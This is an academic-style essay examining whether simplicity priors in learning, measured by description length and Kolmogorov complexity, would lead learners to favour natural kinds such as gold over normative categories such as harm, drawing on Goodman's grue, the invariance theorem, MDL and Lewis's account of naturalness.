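# Do simplicity priors favour natural kinds over normative categories?

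## The question and the argument behind it

Learning a concept from examples means drawing a boundary between the cases that fall under it and the cases that do not. Many boundaries fit any set of examples, and according to one old account, learners prefer the simple ones. An argument about morality builds on this account. According to this argument, groupings such as gold or tigers are simple to describe and groupings such as harm or fairness are not, so a learner that prefers simple boundaries will learn the first kind easily and get the second kind wrong.

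A learner, whether a person or a machine, might see a list of six acts labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Breaking a man's leg, scalding a child and stabbing a stranger are labelled "harmful". Taking a walk, drinking a glass of water and reading a book are labelled "harmless". The labeller meant acts that harm someone, but "causes tissue damage" fits all six labels just as well. "Causes tissue damage" is a *proxy category* here: it agrees with the intended category on the training examples but differs elsewhere. Losing a job, for example, damages no tissue, yet Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, count it among the paradigm harms, along with missing a flight and breaking a leg. A competent operation for appendicitis cuts through tissue but, on most views, harms nobody.

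### Why examples never fix a boundary

A longer list does not remove the problem. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe every act the learner could meet, such as whether there was a blow and whether the other person consented. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, distinguishable acts. Each can fall inside or outside the boundary, so there are 2^1024 possible boundaries. Each labelled act halves that number, so 2^1000 boundaries still fit after 24 labels. Exactly half of the remaining boundaries include any given unlabelled act. A learner that gives them all equal weight therefore assigns a 50% chance that the act falls inside the boundary, even when the other 1,023 acts have labels.

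A well-chosen example rules out a particular rival hypothesis. If the list includes someone being sacked, labelled harmful, "causes tissue damage" no longer fits. But "causes tissue damage or costs someone money" still fits, and it wrongly classifies a public humiliation as harmless.

Any learner that generalises must favour some boundaries over others before it sees any labels. Statisticians call this preference a *prior* when it takes the form of explicit weights on hypotheses. It is usually called a *bias* when it is built into the learner, through the features it registers or the order in which it tries things out. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, retold in *Natural Kinds* (Brzović, 2018), illustrates the same point for predicting the future from the past. The open question is which preference real learners have, and whether it disfavours moral boundaries.

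### Kinds, artefacts and norms

A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects real divisions in the world and supports many inductions. Gold is the standard example. All samples of it share an atomic structure, and as Brzović notes, anyone who identifies a lump as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids. Tigers are a less secure example, because it is now somewhat controversial to count species as natural kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). White things, an example from John Stuart Mill, are not a natural kind, because almost nothing else about a thing follows from its being white.

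Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "natural" with "arbitrary" rather than with "man-made". An element that exists only in laboratories can therefore be a natural kind, while plants with pink flowers do not form one, even though they grow wild.

An *artefact kind*, such as chairs or knives, groups made things, usually by their function or their maker's intention. Its members need not share a material, since a knife can be made of stone or steel. Philosophers disagree about what makes things members of the same artefact kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out the main rival accounts. Amie Thomasson holds that a thing is a chair only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a chair, and its maker's idea of chairs largely matches that of earlier makers. Crawford Elder explains artefact kinds by copying instead. On his account, floor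 lamps have their shape because lamps of that shape lit rooms well and people kept reproducing them.

Thomasson observes that the concept of an artefact often includes norms for how people should treat it. For example, one is supposed to throw a paper towel away after wiping up a spill, but rinse a sponge and keep it. An argument that contrasts artefacts with norms can therefore rely on many artefact kinds, but not all.

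A *normative category*, such as harm or fairness, is one whose application depends on what is good, bad, right or important. Philosophers distinguish *thin* normative concepts, such as good and right, from *thick* ones, such as cruel and murder. Thin concepts evaluate with little or no description, while thick concepts both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness as an example, since a bad act is selfish only if it also involves putting oneself ahead of others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick", held that the way the world is guides the use of thick concepts, while thin ones only guide action. Moral realists reject that contrast because they believe there are objective values that thin concepts can track.

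The descriptive part of a thick concept helps a learner but can also mislead it. Every murder is a killing, which greatly narrows the search. But "killing" is also a readily available proxy for "murder", and it includes killing in self-defence.

Philosophers disagree about whether harm is a normative category. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib quotes Joseph Raz, who held that saying an act causes harm already implies that it is prima facie wrong, so the concept gets its content from the moral theory around it. Others define harm without any theory of right and wrong. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But defining "better off" still requires a view about what is good for people. Harm therefore depends on values in both cases, and the disagreement is about how much moral theory the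 concept contains.

Philosophers who try to define harm face the same problem as the learner. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This classifies simple cases correctly, such as breaking someone's leg or giving her a glass of water. Johansson and Risberg test it on a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the act, so the account implies that the act does not harm him, which is hard to believe. They propose instead that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. This definition is short, but it leaves "adversely affect" unanalysed. Ben Bradley concluded from the failures of earlier definitions that the notion of harm is too messy for serious ethical theory and should be abandoned, as phlogiston was.

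Kinds are in the world, while concepts are in a mind or a machine, and the two can fail to match. People had a concept of jade before anyone knew that the word covered two different minerals, and chemists had a concept of phlogisticated air that corresponded to no kind. Khalidi adds that nobody can compare a concept directly with a kind. The evidence for a match is indirect and comes from how well the concept serves prediction and explanation. Description length, the quantity on which the argument relies, is primarily a property of a concept written in some code, so it is a further claim that short concepts match real kinds.

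### The argument

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a fixed code. Theorists idealise this length as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing described. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a weight that falls as its description length rises, typically halving with each extra bit. The argument uses these two terms and has three premises.

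1. A concept is natural to the degree that description length favours it, either because its definition is short or because having the concept shortens the description of other things.
2. Natural kinds and many artefact kinds do well by that measure, and normative categories do badly.
3. Learning systems are governed by a simplicity prior in that sense.

Conclusion: the boundaries that learners draw will favour kinds over norms.

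Suppose, for illustration, that "harms someone" takes 20 more bits to define than "causes tissue damage". A simplicity prior then gives the learner initial odds of 2^20 to 1, about a million to one, in favour of tissue damage. Labels change these odds only when one hypothesis predicts them better than the other. Both hypotheses fit all six labels in the opening example, so the odds stay the same, and a thousand more labels of the same sort wouldn't change them.

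If norms have longer descriptions than kinds and learners penalise length, the conclusion follows without premise 1, whether or not anyone calls the short concepts "natural". Premise 1 gives a reason to expect the pattern in premise 2 to be general, so that one need not measure gold, tigers and fairness one at a time. Rejecting premise 1 makes the argument harder to establish but does not refute it.

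The words "in that sense" in premise 3 matter more. The conclusion follows only if norms are long on the same measure that learners penalise, and there are several notions of simplicity that could be confused. In a comment on Bricman's *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (2022), Garrett Baker points out that a prior based on circuit complexity (roughly, how many elementary operations must be wired together to compute the answer) differs from one based on the shortest program. A program of a few lines can require an enormous circuit.

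Each premise has opponents. Strong conventionalists reject premise 1 because they hold that scientists construct kinds rather than discover them, so there is no naturalness to measure. John Dupré defends *promiscuous realism*, the view that many cross-cutting classifications are equally legitimate. Florists, for example, count the calla lily as a lily, but botanists do not. Dupré would therefore resist any single ranking. Essentialists think a kind is natural because its members share an essence, however many bits it takes to describe that essence.

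Hedonists and other reductive naturalists dispute Premise 2 because they think "good" picks out a property that a descriptive word also picks out. If that word is "pleasant", as hedonists hold, goodness is exactly as simple as pleasure. Philippa Foot's account of rudeness raises a similar problem for thick concepts, since she held that whatever causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude. Her critics reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone who grants that something is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd. That reply concerns whether condemnation follows from the description. The description could still draw the category's boundary correctly, and description length measures only that boundary.

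As for premise 3, according to exemplar theories in psychology, people store the examples they meet and form no summary rule whose length could matter. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* acknowledges that most theories in its field are of this type but argues against them. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) also report that a concept's description length affects how easily people learn it.

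Moral philosophy has a thesis similar to premise 2, which predates the talk of bits and of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls unnatural categories. John McDowell suggested this *shapelessness thesis*: one might list in non-evaluative words the things to which an evaluative term applies, however long the list, and still find no non-evaluative way of grouping just those things together. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducibly thick is committed to this thesis.

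The shapelessness thesis differs from premise 2 because it is a claim of principle, whereas description length is a matter of degree. Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that the thesis would not follow merely because evaluative categories match patterns too complex for language or thought to capture, and premise 2 asserts something close to such complexity. Väyrynen also finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and contends that whatever makes evaluative terms look shapeless affects a wide range of other terms, perhaps including "pain" and "belief". This seems to me the more damaging point for the contrast between kinds and norms. Norms might still have long descriptions, but so would many categories that have nothing to do with morality.

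The conclusion also conflates having a concept in one's model of the world with applying it to the labels one is given. A clerk in her first week of sorting accident reports knows that losing a job harms people. After forty reports, all about cuts and burns, she may still conclude that "harm" on this form means tissue damage.

Simplicity plays different roles in whether a learner acquires a concept and whether it applies that concept. Whether a learner acquires the concept of harm depends on how much the concept shortens its description of everything it has to predict, and much of what people say and do depends on who they think has harmed whom. Which concept the learner applies to the labels depends on how long each candidate's description is given the learner's existing model of the world, written K(c|W) for a concept c and a model W. The million-to-one handicap remains if W contains only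 tissue damage, but it could shrink to very little if W also contains harm, because a few bits may then be enough to pick out either concept. When the labels fit both concepts equally well, even a small handicap decides which one the learner applies, so the argument may fail for acquiring the concept and still hold for applying it. Finding the concept of harm inside a learner therefore doesn't show how that learner will label the sacking.

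## Description length and the language it is measured in

The 20-bit gap between "harms someone" and "causes tissue damage" was made up as an illustration. To measure a real gap, one has to decide what to describe, fix a code, and look for the shortest description in that code. One can describe the concept itself, use the concept to describe the world, or describe the concept to a learner who already knows a great deal. These options give different numbers, all of which change with the code.

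### Programs, priors and codes

Take a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program. Write |p| for the length in bits of a program p, and U(p) for what U prints when it runs p and stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, since nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. For a concept c, the program has to sort cases instead of printing a string. The concept's *definition length* is the length of the shortest program that gives the right answer for every case z, where c(z) is 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside it:

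K_U(c) = min { |p| : U(p, z) = c(z) for every z }

Ray Solomonoff built a prior on the same idea in 1964. Imagine feeding U a stream of coin flips as its program. The chance that the stream begins with a particular program p is 2^−|p|, so short programs turn up more often than long ones. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string b adds up these chances:

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum covers every program that makes U's output start with b, except those that extend a shorter such program. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this favours strings with shorter programs and strings with more programs. The predicted probability that the bit after x is 1 is λ_U(x1) divided by λ_U(x). Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge on the right probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

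No program can compute K_U. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. The practical obstacle is that some programs never stop. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, one would have to run them all, and there is no general test for which of them will run forever. A limited search gives an upper bound on K_U(x), but there is no general way to tell whether the bound is tight.

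The Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable for a related reason, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces to an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

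Statisticians who need an actual number use *minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It replaces the set of all programs with a class of models and a code that the statistician picks. In the two-part form found in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017), one chooses the model M that minimises

L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D once the model is known. An outcome with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, a result of Claude Shannon's that Chater and Vitányi, in *Simplicity*, use to connect code lengths with probabilities. An elaborate model shortens the data but takes longer to state, so the sum penalises both bad fit and needless detail. Refined versions of MDL encode the data with a whole class of models at once,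 though they are efficient to compute only for a few classes.

Theorems about Kolmogorov complexity do not automatically hold for minimum description length (MDL). Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) quotes Rissanen, who introduced MDL, as saying that the role of algorithmic complexity theory in his work was "inspirational, only".

### Three lengths for one category

The argument about kinds and norms conflates definition length with two other quantities. A small invented data set shows how much the three can differ.

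A warehouse holds 1,000 objects, each of which has or lacks each of eleven features. Half belong to cluster A and half to cluster B. A typical A object has features one to ten, and a typical B object lacks all of them. Each of these ten features takes its cluster's typical value with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. In both clusters, an object has feature eleven with probability 0.5, independently of its other features.

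Across the whole warehouse, about half of the objects have any given feature. A code that goes feature by feature therefore spends one bit on each entry, or 11,000 bits in all. A code with cluster labels first spends 1,000 bits on the labels. Once the label is known, each of the first ten features costs on average

0.05 × log2(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log2(1/0.95) ≈ 0.286 bits

which makes about 2,860 bits for 10,000 entries. Feature eleven still costs 1,000 bits, so the total is about 4,860. The code must also state the probabilities it uses, twenty of them at roughly five bits each, which adds 100. The clusters save about 6,000 bits, and this saving is their *compression gain*.

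Two categories with definitions of the same length can be at opposite ends of the range of compression gain. "Has feature eleven" has the shortest definition possible here, since naming one feature out of eleven takes fewer than four bits. Its compression gain is zero, because knowing whether an object has feature eleven doesn't help in guessing anything else about it. "Has feature one" has an equally short definition but saves about 4,800 bits, because anyone who knows whether an object has feature one can guess each of the next nine features correctly 90.5% of the time.

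The definition of membership in cluster A is somewhat longer. "Has at least six of features one to ten" might take 20 bits in a code suited to counting, and it misclassifies only about one object in 30,000.

Now suppose that an evaluator accepts some objects and rejects others by a rule that takes 200 bits to write out. She accepts about half of each cluster, and her verdicts do not help to predict any single feature. Her category then has a long definition and gives no compression gain on the features. But if the learner also has to describe her 1,000 verdicts, listing them takes 1,000 bits, whereas her rule generates the whole list from 200, a saving of 800 bits. A concept's compression gain therefore depends on the data being described, and a concept that is useless for describing objects may greatly shorten a description of what someone does with them.

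*Conditional complexity*, K(c|W), is the length of the shortest program that decides the category c when given access to a model W. If W contains a thousand stored items, including the two clusters and the evaluator's rule, ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so "whatever she accepts" takes about ten bits to specify. Her rule is no simpler, because its 200 bits are still in W, where they are worth including because they predict her verdicts. In general, K(c) is at most K(W) + K(c|W) plus a small constant, so a long definition has to appear either in W or in the program that uses W. Once it is in W, the learner need not specify it again each time it uses the concept.

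In round numbers of bits:

| Category | Definition length | Compression gain | Length given W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feature eleven | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Has feature one | 4 | 4,800 | 4 |
| Belongs to cluster A | 20 | 6,000 | 10 |
| The evaluator accepts it | 200 | 0 on features, 800 on her verdicts | 10 |

Under a simplicity prior, a learner starting from nothing gives odds of 2^196 to 1 in favour of "has feature eleven" over the evaluator's rule. For a learner that already has W, the odds are 2^6 to 1, or 64 to 1.

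Under premise 1 of the argument, a concept is natural if it has a short definition or a large compression gain. In the warehouse, these two tests give conflicting results for feature eleven, which is among the best categories on definition length and the worst on gain. A preference for short definitions doesn't especially favour the clusters either. If a teacher labels only typical objects "A" or "B", then "has feature one" fits the labels perfectly and is preferred to the true cluster by 16 bits. Short proxies can displace a category whether it reflects the structure of the data or depends on someone's values.

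### The invariance theorem

Naming a feature takes four bits in the warehouse because the code has names for the features. In a code without them the table would look different. The standard reassurance on this point is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant C such that, for every x,

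|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which exists because U is universal. Putting that interpreter in front of any V-program gives a U-program with the same output, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. C is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

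This result is strong for long objects but weak for concept definitions, which are short. If the interpreters take 500 bits, the lengths of a ten-million-bit text in the two languages differ by at most 500 bits. But suppose "harms someone" is 20 bits longer than "causes tissue damage" in U. Moving to V can change each length by up to 500 bits in either direction, so in V "harms someone" could be anywhere from 1,020 bits longer to 980 bits shorter. Prior odds of a million to one for tissue damage could therefore become 2^980 to 1 for harm without violating the theorem.

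The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the sequences get longer. But if one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the difference "can be literally anything", Sterkenburg writes. The second case applies to someone comparing harm with tissue damage, because the objects are already fixed.

A small change to the language can reverse a ranking. Let V be a language in which the one-bit program 0 decides whether an act harms someone, and any program that starts with 1 runs on U with that first bit removed. V is universal. Nothing's shortest description is more than one bit longer in V than in U, and harm takes only one bit. Muhlstein (2020) generalises this in *The Relativity of Induction*: for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them in that order.

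### Grue

Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary words in 1955. For some future time t, an object is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

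Whether grue has a more complicated definition than green depends on the language. In English, the definition of grue mentions a time and two colours. Suppose instead that a language's basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Its speakers would define a thing as green if it is examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen, so their definition of green mentions a time and two colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that the two languages are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties. A rule against predicates whose definitions refer to particular times, like the one Rudolf Carnap proposed, therefore bans grue in English and green in the other language.

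Neth applies the puzzle to Turing machines. On a "natural" machine, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the shortest one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. Two learners with Solomonoff priors, one defined on each machine, can see the same ten zeros and make opposite predictions about the next bit.

The rule "choose the shortest hypothesis" favours green only in a language that already has a short word for green, though this is no reason to expect blue emeralds. The comparison between harm and tissue damage depends on the language in the same way, so premise 2 of the argument is incomplete until its defender names a language. There are four well-known responses.

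### Waiting for more data

Perhaps the choice of language matters only at the start. Any two Solomonoff priors differ by at most a fixed factor, so neither gives zero probability to anything the other treats as possible. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins therefore implies that the two priors' predictions grow arbitrarily close as the data come in, except on a set of sequences to which the priors assign probability zero. The loss from starting with the wrong language is also limited. Suppose a forecaster's loss grows by log2(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which she gave probability p. A bound that Sterkenburg derives for mixtures of predictors then implies that, if a 500-bit interpreter translates between the languages, starting with the wrong one adds at most about 500 bits to her loss over the entire future.

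This works for a forecaster whose data keep coming and eventually separate the hypotheses. But Muhlstein shows that after any finite amount of data, every surviving hypothesis still has some language that favours it. Convergence also concerns only the data the learner observes. Two clerks who see only cuts and burns will come to agree about those, but they can disagree indefinitely about whether a sacking is a harm.

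Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, make this distinction precise. Consider a learner who picks the shortest rule consistent with n random examples. If the true rule takes ℓ bits, then with 95% confidence the learner's error rate on further examples from the same source is at most

(ℓ ln 2 + ln 20) / n

For a 200-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 1.4%. In a language where the same rule takes 700 bits, it is 4.9%, and ten times as many examples bring it down to 0.5%. So a poor language does only modest harm on cases like the training cases. But the bound doesn't identify which rule the learner has picked, and two languages can lead to two rules that both do well on the training source but give different answers on cases from elsewhere.

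Yang and colleagues test this with language models that learn from worked calculations. An ordinary chain-of-thought model writes out its intermediate steps and reads the whole record before each new step. A recursive model starts each sub-calculation on a fresh page and reads only that page. In the mathematical version of the comparison, the two have different description languages, because a rule that requires reading other pages has infinite length for the recursive learner. Given enough data, both models were accurate on calculations like those in training. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy collapsed on records only modestly longer, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts available in the full record, such as copying an intermediate value that happens to equal the final answer throughout the training set. More examples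 from the same set would not remove such a shortcut.

Neth raises the further difficulty that convergence is guaranteed for Solomonoff priors, which nobody can compute, but not for the computable approximations their defenders usually propose. Two priors are sure to converge only if they agree about which events have probability zero. Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability. In Neth's simplest example, one prior treats every bit as a fair coin flip and the other assigns probability 1 to an endless run of zeros. However many zeros appear, the first prior still gives a 50% probability that the next bit is zero, and the second still gives 100%.

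Nobody would seriously propose either of these as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but the same reasoning applies to any two computable priors that rule out different sequences. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such priors may even approach maximal disagreement when updated on the same evidence. One could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences, but this requires assumptions about the world beyond its being computable, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. People and neural networks can run only computable methods, so the convergence theorem does not in general protect them from a bad starting language.

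### Practical codes

A statistician might answer that universal languages cause the trouble and that one should stick to codes people actually use. The warehouse calculation did this and gave definite numbers.

Compression gain requires a restricted baseline code. In a universal language, any program can define cluster A in 20 bits and then use it, so a learner that is given the cluster saves little more than those 20 bits. The 6,000-bit gain is the difference between a code that describes each feature separately and a code that uses clusters. It disappears if the baseline code can also define clusters.

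But practical codes also have grue problems. Suppose a second stock-taker records the same warehouse. Where the first list has "feature one", hers has "exactly one of features one and eleven", and she pairs each of features two to ten with feature eleven in the same way. She records feature eleven as before. Anyone can translate either list into the other, so they contain the same information.

On her list, knowing that an object belongs to cluster A saves no bits. Half of the A objects have feature eleven, which reverses her other ten entries, so within cluster A each of those entries is equally likely to take either value. The category that saves 6,000 bits on her list combines the A objects without feature eleven and the B objects with it. Under her code, this category is the real cluster and A and B are gerrymandered, even though that category is built like grue, with feature eleven in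 place of the date of examination.

A more flexible code, which allowed the other entries to depend on feature eleven, would capture either category in either list with one extra instruction. The savings from the two categories would then differ by no more than a few dozen bits. A large body of data can establish that *some* category saves about 6,000 bits, but those few dozen bits determine whether the learner ends up with the cluster or its grue-like counterpart, and they vary with the list.

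Practical codes make description length measurable, but the lengths depend heavily on the choice of features. If a researcher describes acts by blows, wounds and burns, "causes tissue damage" will have a short description, whereas if she describes them by who ended up worse off, "harms someone" will. Her result is informative about a learner only if the learner starts from similar features.

### A privileged language

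Some languages look more natural than others, and a defender of the argument could try to single one out. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine. According to Sterkenburg, he gave up and came to regard the choice as unavoidable, subjective prior information. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to isolate a version of algorithmic probability that does not depend on the machine, and concluded that there is no way to remove the dependence completely.

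Picking the simplest language doesn't help. Muhlstein notes that a language's simplicity must be measured in some language, and each universal language is the simplest when measured in itself, because all the others then need an interpreter.

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper is mostly about why the success of Solomonoff's predictors does not justify a preference for short programs. The proposed justification is that these predictors favour compressible data and are also reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved that the Solomonoff predictors are exactly those obtained by spreading prior weight over all "effective" hypotheses (roughly, those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below), provided that the weights are effective too. Such a predictor converges on any hypothesis with positive weight. It is therefore reliable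 because it includes every effective hypothesis, whichever ones get the larger weights. The choice of machine and the choice of weights also turn out to be the same choice, so an argument for one language is an argument for one prior, and calling that prior "simple" adds no support.

Short descriptions are scarce in every language. Under the standard condition that Yang and colleagues place on a description language, at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so no language can give every concept a short description. The limit still leaves room for moral concepts, since ten bits are enough to distinguish about a thousand of them. A language could give a short code to every moral word in common use and still have almost all of its capacity left for the concepts of chemistry.

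Goodman's own solution was to favour "green" over "grue" because people have used "green", or words for the same things, in many more past predictions. He called this track record *entrenchment*. This is a plausible description of human practice, but it gives no obvious advantage to kinds over norms, because people have been making predictions about cruelty, injury and theft for at least as long as about gold. Goodman's test would count equally against newly coined moral and chemical categories.

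David Lewis held instead that the world itself privileges certain properties, a view that bears more directly on whether compression makes a concept natural. If one accepts something like this view and measures length in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, the description of harm will probably be very long, but so will the descriptions of chairs and marriages. The contrast between gold and harm would then hold, but premise 3 would require learners to penalise length in that vocabulary. Children learn the word "dog" years before they hear of electrons, which gives little support to the idea that they do.

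### The learner's own code

The last reply is to stop looking for the right language and ask which one a given learner uses. Chater and Vitányi take roughly this position about people. They accept that the choice of language stops mattering in the limit, but add that many testable predictions of the simplicity principle depend on how the mind represents things, which is "highly contentious". Muhlstein reaches a similar view from the mathematics, concluding that all learning is relative to a starting point and that simplicity is relative to it too.

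This reply fits the argument best, because premise 3 is about learners. It also merges the problem of language with conditional complexity. A learner that uses V, which has a one-bit program for harm, behaves almost exactly like one that uses U and whose model W already contains harm and makes it easy to access. The learner prefers the same hypothesis whether we describe it as having a different language or more background knowledge.

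Premise 3 becomes circular if researchers infer a learner's code from what the learner finds easy, because they are then bound to discover that it finds short things easy. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor corresponds to some description-length function and so has *some* simplicity bias. A learner that confused harm with tissue damage would be assigned a long code for harm, so premise 3 would be true of every possible learner and would predict nothing.

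To avoid this, one has to fix the code on independent grounds and then see whether it predicts something new. Chater and Vitányi cite an experiment of this kind by Jacob Feldman, in which people learned concepts built from "and" and "or" faster when the shortest code for the concept was shorter. The code's length doesn't depend on how quickly anyone learned the concept, so the result could have come out differently. A comparable test for norms would fix a learner's features and code on one set of concepts, use them to compute the lengths of "harms someone" and "causes tissue damage", and only then ask the learner about the sacking.

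## Whether compression makes a concept natural

Under premise 1, a concept is natural if it has a short definition or if using it shortens descriptions of other things. David Lewis ranked properties by the length of their definitions, while a line of work that began in statistics ranks categories by how many bits they save. The two rankings differ for some of the best-known scientific kinds, so a defender of the argument has to choose between them.

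### Ranking by length of definition

Lewis's 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals" established a use of "natural" on which being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, philosophers who use the word this way mean an objective difference, so charge would still be the more natural property if people had other interests or had never existed. The most natural properties are called *perfectly natural*. Lewis looked to physics to identify them, and held that a full account of which things have which perfectly natural properties would describe the world completely.

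Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. This measures definition length in a language whose basic words all name perfectly natural properties, so the choice of language is not arbitrary for Lewis, though nobody can yet write that language down.

Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that many properties may have only infinite definitions in such a language. If green and grue each correspond to an endless list of physical conditions, their definitions are equally long and the two properties count as equally natural. Measuring program length instead would help if some finite rule generates the list for green. A program for grue would probably need that rule, a similar rule for blue and a date, so it would be longer. But nobody has written such a rule in the vocabulary of physics.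 Many philosophers who favour Lewis's account also use length only as a rough guide to naturalness.

A worse problem is that the concepts with the shortest definitions are not always the most useful. "Contains an even number of electrons" is very short in the language of physics, yet nobody can infer anything interesting about a teapot from it. "Tiger" would need an enormous definition in the same language, but a zoologist who knows that an animal is a tiger can infer its diet, anatomy and approximate lifespan.

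Pérez Carballo, in *Conceptual Evaluation* (2020), adds the case of pain. Many different physical states might realise pain in different creatures, so its definition is presumably a list of alternatives. Deleting some of them gives a shorter definition of something like "pain in carbon-based beings", which Lewis's ranking would count as more natural than pain. He also borrows an example from chemistry, in which "methane" has a much simpler definition than "saturated hydrocarbon" but is a much less useful concept. This example is weaker if definitions can use rules as well as lists, because "only carbon and hydrogen, with only single bonds" is not much longer than a description of methane. Allowing rules weakens the pain example only if some rule unifies all the ways of being in pain.

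One reply lets every science contribute basic words. On what Jonathan Schaffer calls the scientific conception, minds and molecules are as basic as muons, and all mark real divisions. *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws* considers a similar move, which treats the naturalness of higher-level kinds as primitive. "Pain" and "tiger" then have one-word definitions. But these definitions are short because somebody has already judged the kinds natural and put the words for them in the vocabulary, so length doesn't explain why the kinds are natural.

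### Ranking by bits saved

In 1968, ten years before Rissanen introduced MDL, Chris Wallace and David Boulton wanted a computer to sort things into classes without being told what the classes were. They treated a classification as a way of sending the data in a short message. The message first states how many classes there are, how common each one is and how its members' attributes are distributed. It then gives each thing's class, followed by its attributes in a code that suits that class. The best classification is the one that gives the shortest total message.

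The warehouse from the previous section shows how this method sets the number of classes. With clusters A and B, the message takes about 4,960 bits, including 100 for the probabilities. If we split cluster A into objects with feature eleven and objects without it, the message no longer has to encode that feature for the 500 A objects, which saves 500 bits. But each A object then needs a two-bit class label instead of a one-bit label, which adds 500 bits, and the probabilities for the extra class add about 50 more. The message gets longer, so the method keeps A as one class, even though "has feature eleven" is as short a definition as any in the warehouse.

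Wallace and Boulton's measure is compression gain minus definition length. A class with a long definition can therefore score best if it has enough members and they have enough in common.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays contain an informal version. He imagines a space with one dimension for each property a thing can have, so that each thing is a point. Properties occur together, so the points form clusters, and a good word has a simple boundary around an unusually dense region. Someone who sees that a creature talks and wears clothes can then infer that it has blood and probably ten fingers. Yudkowsky treats a dictionary definition as a pointer to the cluster. "Featherless biped" was a serviceable pointer to human beings until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken, which also fit the description. The phrase works for a listener who already knows about people, so its length is closer to the conditional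 complexity K(c|W) than to the length of a full definition of humanity.

Density in this space depends on which properties we use as its dimensions, just as the savings in the warehouse depended on which features the stock-taker listed.

### Patterns in a very small world

Daniel Dennett proposed in 1991 that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than copying it out bit by bit. Petersen, in *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* (2013), develops this idea in a toy world: a ring of about a million cells, each of which is either filled or empty. A stretch of cells counts as a composite object if it meets three conditions:

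1. The shortest program that prints it is shorter than one that lists its cells.
2. Nobody can split it into parts whose shortest programs take no more bits in total.
3. No longer stretch that contains it has a program as short or shorter.

A run of 10,000 filled cells is an object. If the first 10,000 decimal digits of π, written in binary, come right after it, the combined stretch is also compressible, but printing the two parts separately takes no more code, so condition 2 excludes it. Condition 3 excludes the left half of the run, since a program for the whole run is about equally short. *Composition as pattern* (Petersen 2018) uses the same idea to explain why a cat and a table exist but nothing made up of the two does.

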